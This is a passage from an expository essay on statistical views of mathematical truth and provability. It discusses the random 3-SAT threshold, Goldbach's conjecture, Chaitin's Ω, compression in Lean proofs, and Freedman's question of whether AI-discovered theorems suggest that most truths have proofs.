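If the part in square brackets is less than 1, the whole expression shrinks to zero as n grows. This happens when α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The probability that a formula has any solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, so when α is above 5.19, almost every large formula is unsatisfiable.

When α is below 5.19, the expected number of solutions grows exponentially with n, but a typical formula may still have none. In computer experiments, the share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly all to nearly none around α = 4.27, and the drop gets steeper as n grows. With 1,000 variables and α = 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet hardly any formula has one. The average is so high because the few satisfiable formulas tend to have an enormous number of solutions, since one can often change some variables without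 making a clause false. If one formula in a million had a billion solutions and the rest had none, the average would be 1,000.

Physicists call a sudden change like this a phase transition. They used a technique from the study of disordered magnets to predict that it happens near 4.267 for 3-SAT. Proving such predictions was much harder. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut showed that the drop becomes arbitrarily steep as n grows, but his theorem did not rule out that its position keeps shifting. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that for large enough k the position converges to the value given by the physicists' formula. Their theorem does not cover k = 3. An OpenAI paper has now shown that a limiting threshold exists for every clause length, and mathematicians have already rewritten the argument for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture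 for random k-SAT formulas* (2026).

Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proves that almost all large 3-SAT formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are unsatisfiable. The best earlier upper bound was 4.4898. The proof compares a random formula with a simpler system whose conditions each involve only one variable, which leaves a finite calculation, and Lean has checked it. The threshold therefore cannot be much higher than the physicists predicted, though this bound does not rule out a lower one.

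### Statements that are true, provable or easy to prove

These theorems give the share of true statements in a huge family without deciding any statement individually. But Freedman's phrase "truth (or provability)" could refer to the share of statements that are true, the share that have a proof, or the share that have a proof short enough to find, and these shares can be very different.

In 3-SAT, every true statement can be proved by checking all 2ⁿ choices of values, but some have much shorter proofs. If a formula with 1,000 variables is satisfiable, a list of 1,000 values proves it. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a typical formula just above the threshold is unsatisfiable. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that such proofs are almost always exponentially long in resolution, a simple proof system in which each step combines two clauses. More powerful systems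 might allow shorter proofs. So as α passes 4.27, the typical true statement changes from "this formula has a solution", which is easy to prove once a solution is found, to "this formula has no solution", for which only very long proofs are known.

Freedman and his three coauthors discuss such statements in their March paper, *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues 2026). They write that the shortest proofs are believed to be exponentially long, and that radically shorter ones would contradict P ≠ NP. The second claim doesn't quite follow, because short proofs might exist without any fast way to find them. Ruling out short proofs requires a stronger assumption, NP ≠ coNP, and even that concerns the hardest formulas, not typical ones.

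The word "exponentially" is also out of date. When a deterministic algorithm searches for a solution and finds none, the record of its run proves that there is none, so faster algorithms mean shorter proofs. One earlier algorithm takes about 2^(0.4092n) steps for a formula with n variables. For 100 variables, that is two trillion steps, while a full check would need to try 10³⁰ choices of values. After the March paper, Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. This algorithm may not help with formulas of ordinary size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) is about how large a formula must be before the new method's guaranteed running time beats the older ones. The proofs may still be hopelessly long, though shorter than the authors had assumed.

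### Diophantine equations in bulk and one by one

Bulk math about Diophantine equations is much older than AI. For example, if a and b are given whole numbers, the equation ax + by = 1 has a solution in whole numbers x and y exactly when no prime divides both a and b. So 3x + 5y = 1 has the solution x = 2, y = −1, but 4x + 6y = 1 has none, because its left side is always even. A prime p divides both a and b in one case out of p², and multiplying the factors 1 − 1/p² for all primes gives 6/π², so about 61% of these equations have a solution.

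Number theorists have found similar statistics for elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, from which one can construct infinitely many others in fractions, starting with x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The rank of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate such an infinite family, and a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many solutions. Manjul Bhargava and Arul Shankar listed the curves by the size of a and b and proved that the average rank is less than 1 and that a positive share of the curves has rank 0. Number theorists have long conjectured that half have rank 0 and half rank 1, with higher ranks too rare to affect the percentages.

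The October manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is about deciding, one equation at a time, whether an equation has solutions in fractions. No algorithm can always do this. The obvious way to prove it was to find extra equations that force an unknown fraction to be whole. Any whole-number problem would then become a problem about fractions, so an algorithm for fractions would also decide whole-number equations, which is already known to be impossible. Similarly, one can force a whole number x to be non-negative by adding the equation x = a² + b² + c² + d², which has whole-number solutions exactly when x is not negative. Leech and colleagues explain that nobody could find suitable equations for fractions, and that OpenAI's 62-page proof does not use them.

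The theorem implies that some true statements about these equations have no proof. Suppose that whenever an equation has no solution in fractions, one could prove this from some fixed set of reliable axioms. A computer could then alternate between trying fractions and trying proofs, and would eventually determine whether any given equation has a solution. Since no algorithm can do that, some equations have no solution, but this can't be proved from those axioms.

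Stronger axioms may settle some of these cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives the example of Goodstein's theorem, which concerns sequences of whole numbers and can be proved in set theory but not from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The share of statements that are provable therefore depends on the axioms.

None of this rules out bulk math. The result on Hilbert's tenth problem shows only that every algorithm must fail on some equations. Those equations might be so rare that an algorithm could answer correctly 99.99% of the time and give no answer for the rest.

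### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in 2024, is probably the closest thing so far to what Freedman imagines. It studies laws for an operation x∘y that combines two elements into one. One such law is x∘y = y∘x, which means that the order of the elements does not matter. The participants listed all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

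Many of the implications are easy to settle. For example, under the law x∘y = z∘w, the operation gives the same result for all elements. This law implies x∘y = y∘x, because z can be y and w can be x. The reverse implication is false, because addition satisfies x + y = y + x but does not always give the same result. Other implications took months of work. Together, people and conventional automated provers settled all 22 million, and Lean checked the answers. About 37% of the implications are true.

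But 37% is a poor measure of how closely typical laws are related. About a third of the laws on the list can hold only if there is just one element. For example, x = y∘z makes every x equal to the same thing. Such a law implies all the others, since every law holds when there is only one element, and these trivial cases account for most of the true implications. If the participants had removed such laws first, the percentage would have been much lower.

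Provability also works differently here than for Diophantine equations. Every true implication between laws has a proof by repeated substitution, as Garrett Birkhoff showed in the 1930s. Yet no algorithm can decide all such implications, so there can be no general formula for how long a proof might have to be. (If there were one, a computer could simply try every proof up to that length.)

### Which mathematics people keep

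The threshold is interesting, although few people would want to know whether any particular one of the millions of random formulas behind it has a solution. Both of Freedman's 2026 papers are about what distinguishes the mathematics people value from everything else that follows from the axioms.

The March paper's answer is compression. A definition is an abbreviation, and abbreviations can save an enormous amount of space if they build on one another. Writing 2,026 with only a symbol for one takes 2,026 symbols. With extra symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand, it takes ten symbols (two thousands, two tens and six ones). Each new symbol of this kind multiplies the range of numbers one can write briefly by ten.

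This works because the order of the ones doesn't matter. When order matters, even a two-letter alphabet gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 letters, and a modest number of abbreviations can shorten very few of them by much. Aksenov and colleagues prove versions of both facts. They model all formal mathematics with strings in which order matters, and human mathematics with collections in which it doesn't.

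They then test the models on Lean's mathematical library, which had about 464,000 entries in the version they used. For each entry, they measure its length as written, the number of layers of definitions beneath it, and its length after every definition is expanded into basic terms. Entries usually take 50 to 120 words and symbols to write, however many layers they rest on, but the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. They conclude that human mathematics is a thin part of formal mathematics where definitions make statements exponentially shorter.

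The measurements fit this view but are weak evidence for it. If an entry uses something from the layer below twice, its expanded length is at least twice as long as that of the thing it uses, so almost any library that reuses its own results would show the same pattern. The library also contains only mathematics that somebody thought worth including. Showing that compression sets human mathematics apart would require a sample of mathematics that people did not want.

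The paper proposes two measures of how interesting an entry is: its expanded length divided by its written length, and the length of its proof divided by the length of its statement. The second measure easily gives high scores to uninteresting theorems. One example is the theorem that a system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, where k is a huge number with a short description. The statement is short and the proof extremely long, but changing k gives endless similar theorems, and few people would care about each one. The paper therefore suggests a refinement, similar to Google's PageRank, that would also raise an entry's score when other valuable entries depend on it.

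Barkeshli and colleagues set out a broader research programme, with few measurements so far. They picture all provable statements as a network in which each step of reasoning leads from some statements to another. The network grows very quickly. Starting with ten statements and joining every pair with "and" gives about 100 new ones, then 10,000, and after five rounds about 10³². Nearly all of these statements are worthless, so the researchers want AI systems to learn which parts of the network to explore. They also hope that data from this exploration will lead to "statistical models of provability", much as physicists measure one feature of a random shape to find which simple model describes it.

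They estimate that a prover with b plausible options at each step takes time proportional to about bᵐ to find a proof of m steps, which is why short proofs matter so much. Even if good judgement reduces b to 1.1, a thousand times more computing power adds only about 72 steps to the longest proof the prover can find. Better definitions help more because they make the proofs shorter.

The paper leaves open why people keep the mathematics they do. Some property of the network might distinguish this mathematics from the rest, in which case an AI that knew nothing about people could find it too. Or the choice might depend on human minds and history, in which case mathematics would be "more like art and/or engineering" and an AI would first have to understand people.

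### Compression in AI-written proofs

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compares compression in AI-written and human proofs. The study uses 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's collection, containing about 26,000 proofs of at least ten steps, and about 143,000 proofs from Lean's library. It also uses smaller sets, including human research projects and a formalization of sphere packing by an AI system called Gauss.

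Aryal looks at the intermediate claims inside each proof. Proving a claim once and using it three times usually makes the whole proof shorter, because the claim's proof doesn't have to be written out twice more. A claim used only once makes the proof slightly longer, because the claim itself has to be stated. For each proof, Aryal therefore removes all the intermediate claims, works out how much shorter the result could become if every repeated argument worth naming were stated as a claim, and calculates how much of that saving the author's own claims achieve.

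| Collection | Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer | Share of possible saving achieved | The same, without automated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's library | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss (sphere packing) | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The last column covers only proofs that call no automated tactics, which are commands that make Lean produce part of a proof by itself. The parts Lean produces often contain a lot of repetition that no author could remove. Automation explains most of the difference in length between OpenAI's proofs and the library's, and much, but by no means all, of the difference in compression. OpenAI's model states many claims that it uses only once and leaves out others that would have saved space.

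Editing may explain some of the rest, because other contributors review and shorten proofs before they enter Lean's library. But the human research projects, which are a fairer comparison, also do much better than OpenAI's. There are only eleven of them, so their figures are less certain.

These savings are tiny compared with the 10¹⁰⁴ in the March paper. Reusing the authors' own claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any collection. Aryal counts exact repetitions within a single proof, while Aksenov and colleagues count definitions that the whole library shares, so the study does not directly test their theory. It also does not count general lemmas that apply to several different cases, which save mathematicians most of their effort. Still, it suggests that compression depends partly on how someone writes a proof, not only on the theorem. A program that used compression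 to look for interesting mathematics could therefore undervalue a good theorem because its first proof was clumsy.

### What a new field would need

Random k-SAT became a field because it has a natural way to draw statements at random and a quantity that anyone can measure. Elliptic curves have both too, since we can list them by the size of their coefficients. Most of mathematics has no such list. A random sample of all provable statements would consist almost entirely of padding, such as known facts joined by "and". We also can't infer what share of open problems OpenAI's model can solve from its 9% success rate on some 4,000 problems, because nobody drew those problems at random.

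Choosing how to generate random examples can be hard, as it is for knots. One could draw a random diagram with 100 crossings, or join 100 random points in space into a closed loop, and there is no reason to expect that the same share of the results could be untangled into a plain loop. In 2006, Nathan Dunfield and William Thurston proposed generating random three-dimensional spaces by gluing two standard pieces together along their surfaces after a random sequence of twists. Freedman could start with this method in his own field, though other methods might give different statistics.

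Barkeshli and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on random Diophantine equations. For each equation, the system would have to show how to find the solutions or argue that finding them is intrinsically hard. The problems quickly get harder as the number of unknowns and the highest power increase, so these two numbers could serve the same purpose as α in 3-SAT. One could measure the share of equations that a model settles with a fixed amount of computing power.

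That share would depend on the model as well as on the equations. The threshold for 3-SAT, by contrast, stays near 4.27 whichever program looks for the solutions. If models of very different ability all began to fail at the same number of unknowns, that limit would probably reflect a similar property of Diophantine equations. The experiment would be measuring the models' ability instead if the limit changed with every new release.

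## Whether most true statements have proofs

Freedman suspects that most true statements have a proof, a view he came to only after the October release. He used to picture someone looking up at the sky through a willow tree. Each point of the sky was a truth and the tree was made of proofs, so a truth had a proof only if the tree covered it. He now pictures a "vastly overlapping jungle" in which many different proofs cover a typical point, and he expects "to see less sky".

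Freedman always knew that a theorem can have many proofs. Someone once asked the mathematician Irving Kaplansky how the topologist William Thurston proved a certain result, and Kaplansky answered, "Any way he wants." Freedman feels that AI systems have a similar command of mathematics.

His inference depends on how proofs are distributed among true statements. Suppose leaves land on the sky at random, with an average of λ leaves over each point. The share of the sky that stays blue is then e^(−λ), which is 37% for an average of one leaf, 5% for three and less than 0.005% for ten. Likewise, if typical theorems have many proofs and proofs are spread at random, almost every true statement has one. But real leaves grow on branches, and a tree can be thick in one place and bare in another. The inference fails if proofs tend to miss some kinds of true statements, or if the theorems in the release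 are not typical.

### Facts that are true for no reason

Freedman worries about statements that are "true, but for no good reason", a phrase he learned from Scott Aaronson. Such statements hold only because the odds favour them, and they have no structure that anyone could use to build a proof. The idea appeared earlier in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, which describes infinitely many facts that are "true for no reason" in a precise sense.

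They are the binary digits of a number he calls Ω. If a computer program is chosen by tossing a coin for each bit until the program is complete, Ω is the probability that it eventually stops. Each program of N bits comes up with probability 1/2ᴺ, so Ω is the sum of 1/2ᴺ over all programs that stop. If a machine had only the programs 0, 10 and 11, and only the last ran forever, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/4, or 0.11 in binary.

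For a real computer, someone who knew the first N digits of Ω could work out which programs of N bits or fewer ever stop. They would run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop. Once the total reached the known digits, no other program of N bits or fewer could stop, because it would push the total too high. A program of at most a few thousand bits can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The first few thousand digits of Ω would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that no such number exists.

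No finite set of axioms can supply all this information. Chaitin shows that determining N digits of Ω takes about N bits of axioms. Each later digit is still either 0 or 1, but nobody can prove which without adding an axiom that contains as much information as the answer.

Chaitin cannot point to one of these digits and give its value. The physicist Freeman Dyson offered a specific example in 2005: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For instance, 512 reversed is 215, not 125. The digits of large powers of two look random, so one can estimate the chance of a match. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and only two of them are powers of five. Four are powers of two, so the chance that reversing one of them gives a power of five is about 8 in 9 billion. Each extra digit makes a match roughly ten times less likely. The total chance for all powers of two above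 a billion is less than one in a billion, and the smaller ones are easy to check.

Dyson then argued that his statement has no proof, because a proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits. The digits of powers of three do have such a property. A number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is, and reversing the digits doesn't change the sum. The reverse of a power of three is therefore always a multiple of three, so it is never a power of two.

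This conclusion is premature, because the digits of powers of two are not random in Chaitin's sense. A one-line program prints them all. Nobody knows a property of these digits that would yield a proof, but nobody has shown that there isn't one. Dyson's specific statement has not been shown to be one of the unprovable truths that Chaitin proved exist, and Chaitin's proof does not identify any.

### The odds in favour of Goldbach's conjecture

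Freedman suggests that Goldbach's conjecture may also be true for no good reason. He repeats a joke that the conjecture is difficult "because you are not supposed to add primes". Primes are defined by multiplication, so it is not obvious why they should have anything to do with sums.

We can estimate the odds by again treating each number near n as prime with probability 1/ln n. An even n splits into two parts in about n/2 ways, so if the two parts are independent, the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is n/(2(ln n)²). For n = 100 this gives about two, but the actual number is six: 3 + 97, 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59 and 47 + 53.

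Gowers (2023) explains in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that most of the discrepancy comes from ignoring small factors. If n is a multiple of three and p is a prime other than three, then n − p cannot be a multiple of three, which makes it more likely to be prime. Multiples of three should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers of similar size. For example, 96 has seven and 98 has three. With such corrections, the formula matches the tables remarkably well.

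Computers have checked the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Even the uncorrected formula predicts about 10¹⁵ representations for a number that large. In a random model, a number expected to have m representations has a chance of about e^(−m) of having none. The chance of a failure just beyond the checked range therefore has more than 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Including every larger even number multiplies this chance by only about 2,000. If people had checked only up to 1,000, the same calculation would give a chance of about 0.2% that the conjecture fails somewhere.

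None of this is a proof, because the primes are not random. The simplest random model also predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. That obstacle is obvious, but a proof of Goldbach's conjecture has to rule out every possible obstacle, including any that first appears far beyond 4 × 10¹⁸.

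Patterns in the primes sometimes break very late. The standard estimate of the number of primes up to n is too high for every n that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. This first happens somewhere below 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it effectively also counts squares of primes at half weight. The error changes sign only when enough of the zeta function's oscillations line up. But this error is tiny compared with the number of primes. To break Goldbach's conjecture, an effect would have to eliminate all 10¹⁵ or more expected ways of writing some even number as a sum of two primes.

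Goldbach's conjecture could be true and still have no proof. For any even number greater than 2, a short calculation finds two primes that add up to it, but checking every even number this way would take infinitely many calculations. A proof is finite, so it has to cover all the even numbers through something they have in common. If the only relevant thing they have in common is that each is very likely to be a sum of two primes, a proof may have nothing to use.

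However, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the odds are a reliable guide. They have proved that every odd number from 9 onwards is the sum of three odd primes, and that the even numbers that break Goldbach's conjecture, if there are any, make up a vanishing share of all even numbers. In 2023 Gowers described the Riemann hypothesis, like Goldbach's conjecture, as something to expect if the primes behave randomly, and the hypothesis now has a proof. G. H. Hardy and Littlewood showed in the 1920s that the generalized version limits the number of exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture up to n to roughly √n. These results support Freedman, because they show that a statement can have a proof even if it claims only that nothing unusual happens.

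### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any set of axioms leaves some true statement about whole numbers without a proof, provided that the axioms include basic arithmetic, a computer program could list them, and nothing false follows from them. He encoded statements and proofs as numbers, which let him construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when G has no proof from the axioms. If G had a proof, it would be false, and something false would follow from the axioms. So G has no proof, and is therefore true.

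The theorem applies to one set of axioms at a time. Adding G as an axiom gives it a one-line proof, although the larger set then has its own unprovable truth. As Chaitin points out, Gödel left open whether such truths are isolated or include many important ones. Logicians can turn G into the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers, but nobody would have been interested in that equation for its own sake. The theorem gives no reason to think Goldbach's conjecture is unprovable.

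The theorem doesn't give the proportion of unprovable truths either. If a true statement G has no proof, then neither does "G and 1 + 1 = 2", "G and 1 + 2 = 3", and so on. Adding the same equations to a provable truth gives endlessly many provable ones, so the proportion depends on how one lists the statements. Freedman presumably means statements that a mathematician might care about, and logic has no definition of those.

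If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation would prove this. So if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it must be true. Anyone who showed that it is undecidable from the usual axioms would therefore also prove it, using somewhat stronger assumptions. The same is true of Dyson's statement about reversed powers. Nobody can demonstrate that one of these statements is true for no reason, because the demonstration would itself be a reason.

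### Which truths need a reason

Gowers wanted to explain why mathematicians feel sure of statements that they can't prove. He proposes a "no-coincidence principle", which says that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. His best example is the number e^(π√163), which equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. The chance that a number built from π, e and a square root would be so close to a whole number is about one in a trillion. Number theory explains the coincidence by writing the number as a sum that starts with the whole number 640,320³ + 744 and whose later terms are all tiny.

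Gowers's broader "no-miracle principle" covers surprises that have no natural probability. If P equalled NP, computers' ability to multiply quickly would guarantee a fast way to find the prime factors of a large number. Gowers thinks this would be a miracle, though hardly a coincidence, and would need an explanation.

A very large exception to Goldbach's conjecture would be a coincidence of this kind. It would be an even number n for which n − p is not prime for any of the more than 10¹⁵ primes p below n. There would have to be a reason for this, and nobody has found a hint of one in centuries of work on the primes. So mathematicians are confident that the conjecture is true.

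On this account, the conjecture could be true without a reason, but it could not be false without one. Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with the observation that many problems in his field are hard because solving them means proving that the expected thing happens, and there may be no explanation for why it does. The two principles are therefore compatible with many unprovable truths, as long as those truths are unsurprising. Freedman's view is stronger. He suspects that most truths have proofs unless something specific prevents it, so the absence of a proof usually needs a reason too.

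The opposite view has support from complexity theory. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, argues that many truths have only proofs far too long to be useful. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture failed for some thousand-digit number n. One could prove this by showing, for every prime p below n, that n − p is not prime, but the proof would have to cover roughly 10⁹⁹⁶ cases. It would exist in principle, and in Freedman's picture it would cover its point of the sky, but nobody could write it down or learn anything from it.

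DeDeo argues that truths without reasonably short proofs are common, citing logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. If NP ≠ coNP, as most experts believe, at least 2^(εn) of these formulas of length n have no reasonably short proof, where ε is some positive constant. New axioms cannot give all of them short proofs unless we add a long axiom for each one.

This shows that there are many such truths, but not that most truths are like this. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. If ε were 1/2, at least 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ formulas of length 1,000 would be hard, but they could be as few as one in 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ of the strings of that length. DeDeo also takes the no-coincidence principle to mean that true statements in general have good reasons, but Gowers claims this only for surprising ones. For example, it is unsurprising when a random 3-SAT formula with too many clauses has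 no solution, so Gowers's claim still holds if the shortest proof is hopelessly long.

DeDeo is more persuasive on how mathematicians choose what to work on. A mathematician who trusts the principle will discard any claim that seems to need a coincidence that has no reason behind it, and will never find out if the claim was true. DeDeo also suggests that mathematicians adjust the objects they study until interesting facts about them have manageable proofs. If so, a typical list of open problems favours statements that somebody can prove, even before an AI system has tried any of them.

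### Theorems with more than one proof

Freedman's evidence is the "diversity of proofs (even of the same theorem)" in the October release, but he doesn't name any theorem with several proofs. The release has almost two manuscripts for each result, but manuscripts grouped under the same result often prove different theorems, so the number of manuscripts is not a good guide to how many proofs each theorem has.

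The clearest example is in the group on the Unique Games Conjecture. One problem, Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two sets so that as many lines as possible run between them. The best method known, by Michel Goemans and David Williamson, always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. Another problem, Vertex Cover, is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. A simple method is to pick any line that has no chosen end, choose both its ends, and repeat until no such line is left. The picked lines never share a point, and any solution must include at least one end of each, so this method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary.

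Researchers showed long ago that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, doing better than 87.8% or a factor of two is NP-hard. Both limits therefore follow from the new proof of the conjecture. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the release also contains independent, direct proofs of both, along with direct proofs of limits for two other network problems that were already known to follow from the conjecture. So at least four theorems now have two proofs each. The conjecture itself has only one so far, although Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson there may be another.

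Both routes ultimately rest on the hardness of 3SAT, so they are not completely separate. In Freedman's picture, they are leaves on the same branch, whereas the random model assumes that a second leaf lands independently of the first.

Other recent theorems have more than one proof too. OpenAI has two proofs that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and the Komlós conjecture has at least three proofs. The October partial result on the Riemann hypothesis now also follows from the full hypothesis, which gives it a second proof if Anthropic's argument for the full hypothesis does not rely on the October result.

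Counting proofs requires a rule for when two of them are different. Anyone can add a useless step to a proof, so if that made a new proof, every theorem would have infinitely many. Proofs that look different can also be the same. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof is a picture in which a single tile grows into a two-by-two square by adding an L-shaped strip of three tiles, then into a three-by-three square by adding a strip of five, and so on. Another uses the identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². These are the same proof because the strip that enlarges an n-by-n square has 2n + 1 tiles.

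Pairing the numbers from the two ends gives a really different proof. Both 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 equal 8, so the average is 4, and four numbers with an average of 4 add up to 16. This argument works for any evenly spaced list, such as 5, 8, 11 and 14, where the picture of a growing square doesn't help.

A reasonable test is therefore to try extending two arguments and see whether they prove different things. The two proofs of the Max-Cut limit pass this test because one proves and uses the Unique Games Conjecture, while the other does not need it. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a harder case because they seem to use similar techniques. Lean can confirm that all these proofs are correct, but its kernel cannot measure whether two proofs share an idea.

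### The problems that stayed open

Even if every theorem in the release had ten proofs, we would learn little about the statements outside it, because statements with many proofs are easier to prove. Suppose that 300 truths have no proof, 300 have one and 300 have ten, and that a model has a 5% chance of finding any particular proof. It will prove none of the first 300, about 15 of those with one proof and about 120 of those with ten. Nearly nine in ten of the theorems it proves will have ten proofs. Someone who looked only at these theorems would think that most truths have many proofs, even though a third of the 900 have none.

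According to figures from Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried in the actual test.

These failures are also weak evidence against Freedman, because a proof may exist even if a model cannot find it with the modest computing power that OpenAI reports for an average result. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP had no known proof when OpenAI published the release, but both had one before the end of November. An observer in October would have seen blue at both points.

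The release also contains proofs that certain other proofs are impossible. One concerns the Partition Principle, which holds that a set cannot be divided into more parts than it has elements. This seems obvious, and it follows directly from the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick an element from every part at once, even when there are infinitely many parts. One of the manuscripts shows that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice, settling a question that had been open for about a century. Freedman expects gaps of this kind, where something can't be proved and there is a good reason why. But a gap can be recognized only when there is such a reason. If Dyson was right about his powers of two, a model that worked on them would fail, and no one could tell that failure from any other.

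Freedman feels that you can tie one of the AI's hands behind its back "and still have them prove it", and researchers could test this directly. OpenAI could choose a hundred of its theorems at random, forbid the main method of each published proof, and ask the model for another. Mathematicians would then judge whether the new proofs are different. A high success rate would confirm his jungle picture for theorems that already have a proof.

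To test whether most true statements have proofs, researchers would need statements that nobody had selected for being interesting or likely to have a proof. Dyson's example could supply them. For many pairs of whole numbers a and b, one could ask whether reversing the digits of a large power of a ever gives a power of b. Some cases have easy proofs, because reversing a number's digits preserves divisibility by 3 and by 11. For others, such as 2 and 5 or 2 and 7, the only known argument is that a match is extremely unlikely. If models proved many of these, that would be much better evidence for Freedman's view than any number of further proofs of the Max-Cut limit.

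## Whether AI can have a new idea

Even an AI system that can prove almost anything might be relying entirely on other people's ideas. In the spring of 2026, Freedman thought AI could form the "closure" of human mathematical knowledge, and by the summer, its "convex hull". After the October release, he writes, "it feels like more". But he doubts that anyone can tell whether an idea lies in the hull of all known facts or is completely new.

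He also leaves open whether AI can "jump", that is, reach an idea other than by deduction or by recombining what is already known. The word comes from *LLMs can't jump* (2026), in which Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot do this.

### Closure and convex hull

In geometry, the closure of a set of points adds only the points that the set comes arbitrarily close to. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so their closure includes 0. The convex hull adds every weighted average of the points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 100%. The hull of the three points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a filled triangle. It contains (1, 1), which is half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others, but not (3, 3). The closure of the same three points is just those points, because they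 don't come arbitrarily close to any other point.

Known mathematics is a finite list of facts, so its literal closure would add nothing. Freedman presumably means that in the spring AI could fill small gaps, such as a missing case of a known theorem. Reaching the convex hull would mean combining methods from anywhere in mathematics.

Logicians use "closure" differently. The deductive closure of a set of axioms is everything that follows from them, so it contained the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. If Freedman had meant deductive closure, AI would have had no provable theorems left to reach after the spring. A new idea in mathematics therefore has to be something like a definition, a construction or a strategy that brings a proof within reach, not simply a new theorem.

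### Almost everything new lies outside the hull

Whether an idea is a mixture of others depends on the coordinates used to measure ideas, and there are no agreed coordinates for mathematical ideas. Suppose someone knows two rectangles, one 1 cm wide and 100 cm tall, the other 100 cm wide and 1 cm tall. Averaging their widths and heights gives a square with sides of 50.5 cm, and no mixture of the two gives a square with sides of 10 cm. But if one averages the logarithms of the lengths, the 10 cm square is exactly halfway between them. Using logarithms is reasonable here because it preserves the area, which is 100 square cm for both rectangles and the 10 cm square.

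The hull is also a strange test of originality when there are many coordinates. Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions describe an idea, such as whether it uses geometry or involves randomness. The possible sets of answers, about a million in all, are the corners of a twenty-dimensional cube, and no corner is a mixture of other corners. So even if people already knew every combination but one, the last would lie outside the hull of the others, although each of its answers is familiar from known ideas.

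Points that are not at corners behave in much the same way. Suppose each idea has 100 coordinates, each a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, a typical new point lies about √100 = 10 units from the centre. The distance each known point reaches in the direction of the new one follows the same bell curve, so the chance that it gets to 10 is less than one in 10²³. The furthest of a million known points reaches only about 5. A mixture can't reach further in that direction than the furthest point in it, so the new point is almost certainly outside the hull.

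In 2021 Yann LeCun, who now chairs the research board at Freedman's company, and two colleagues argued that image-recognition programs therefore nearly always work outside the hull of their training images, even when they are only recognizing another cat. Real ideas are not random points. They may lie on a much thinner surface within the space of possible ideas, where the test would be harder to pass, but nobody has found such a surface for mathematics. Until someone does, going beyond the convex hull is a smaller achievement than it sounds.

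*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery, without using geometry, as a true statement that the model did not see in training. The paper starts from a theory of hallucination whose assumptions make discoveries practically impossible for any learning algorithm. It therefore adds a small frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it, and derives a limit on the expected amount of discovery for a given amount of hallucination on the frontier. Mathematicians can tolerate more hallucination than most scientists because Lean rejects false proofs. But the definition is too broad for Freedman's purposes, since the sum of two long numbers that nobody has ever added would count as a discovery.

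### Zahavy's argument from Einstein

Zahavy begins with a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and compares those with experience. Zahavy asks which kind of reasoning could produce the jump.

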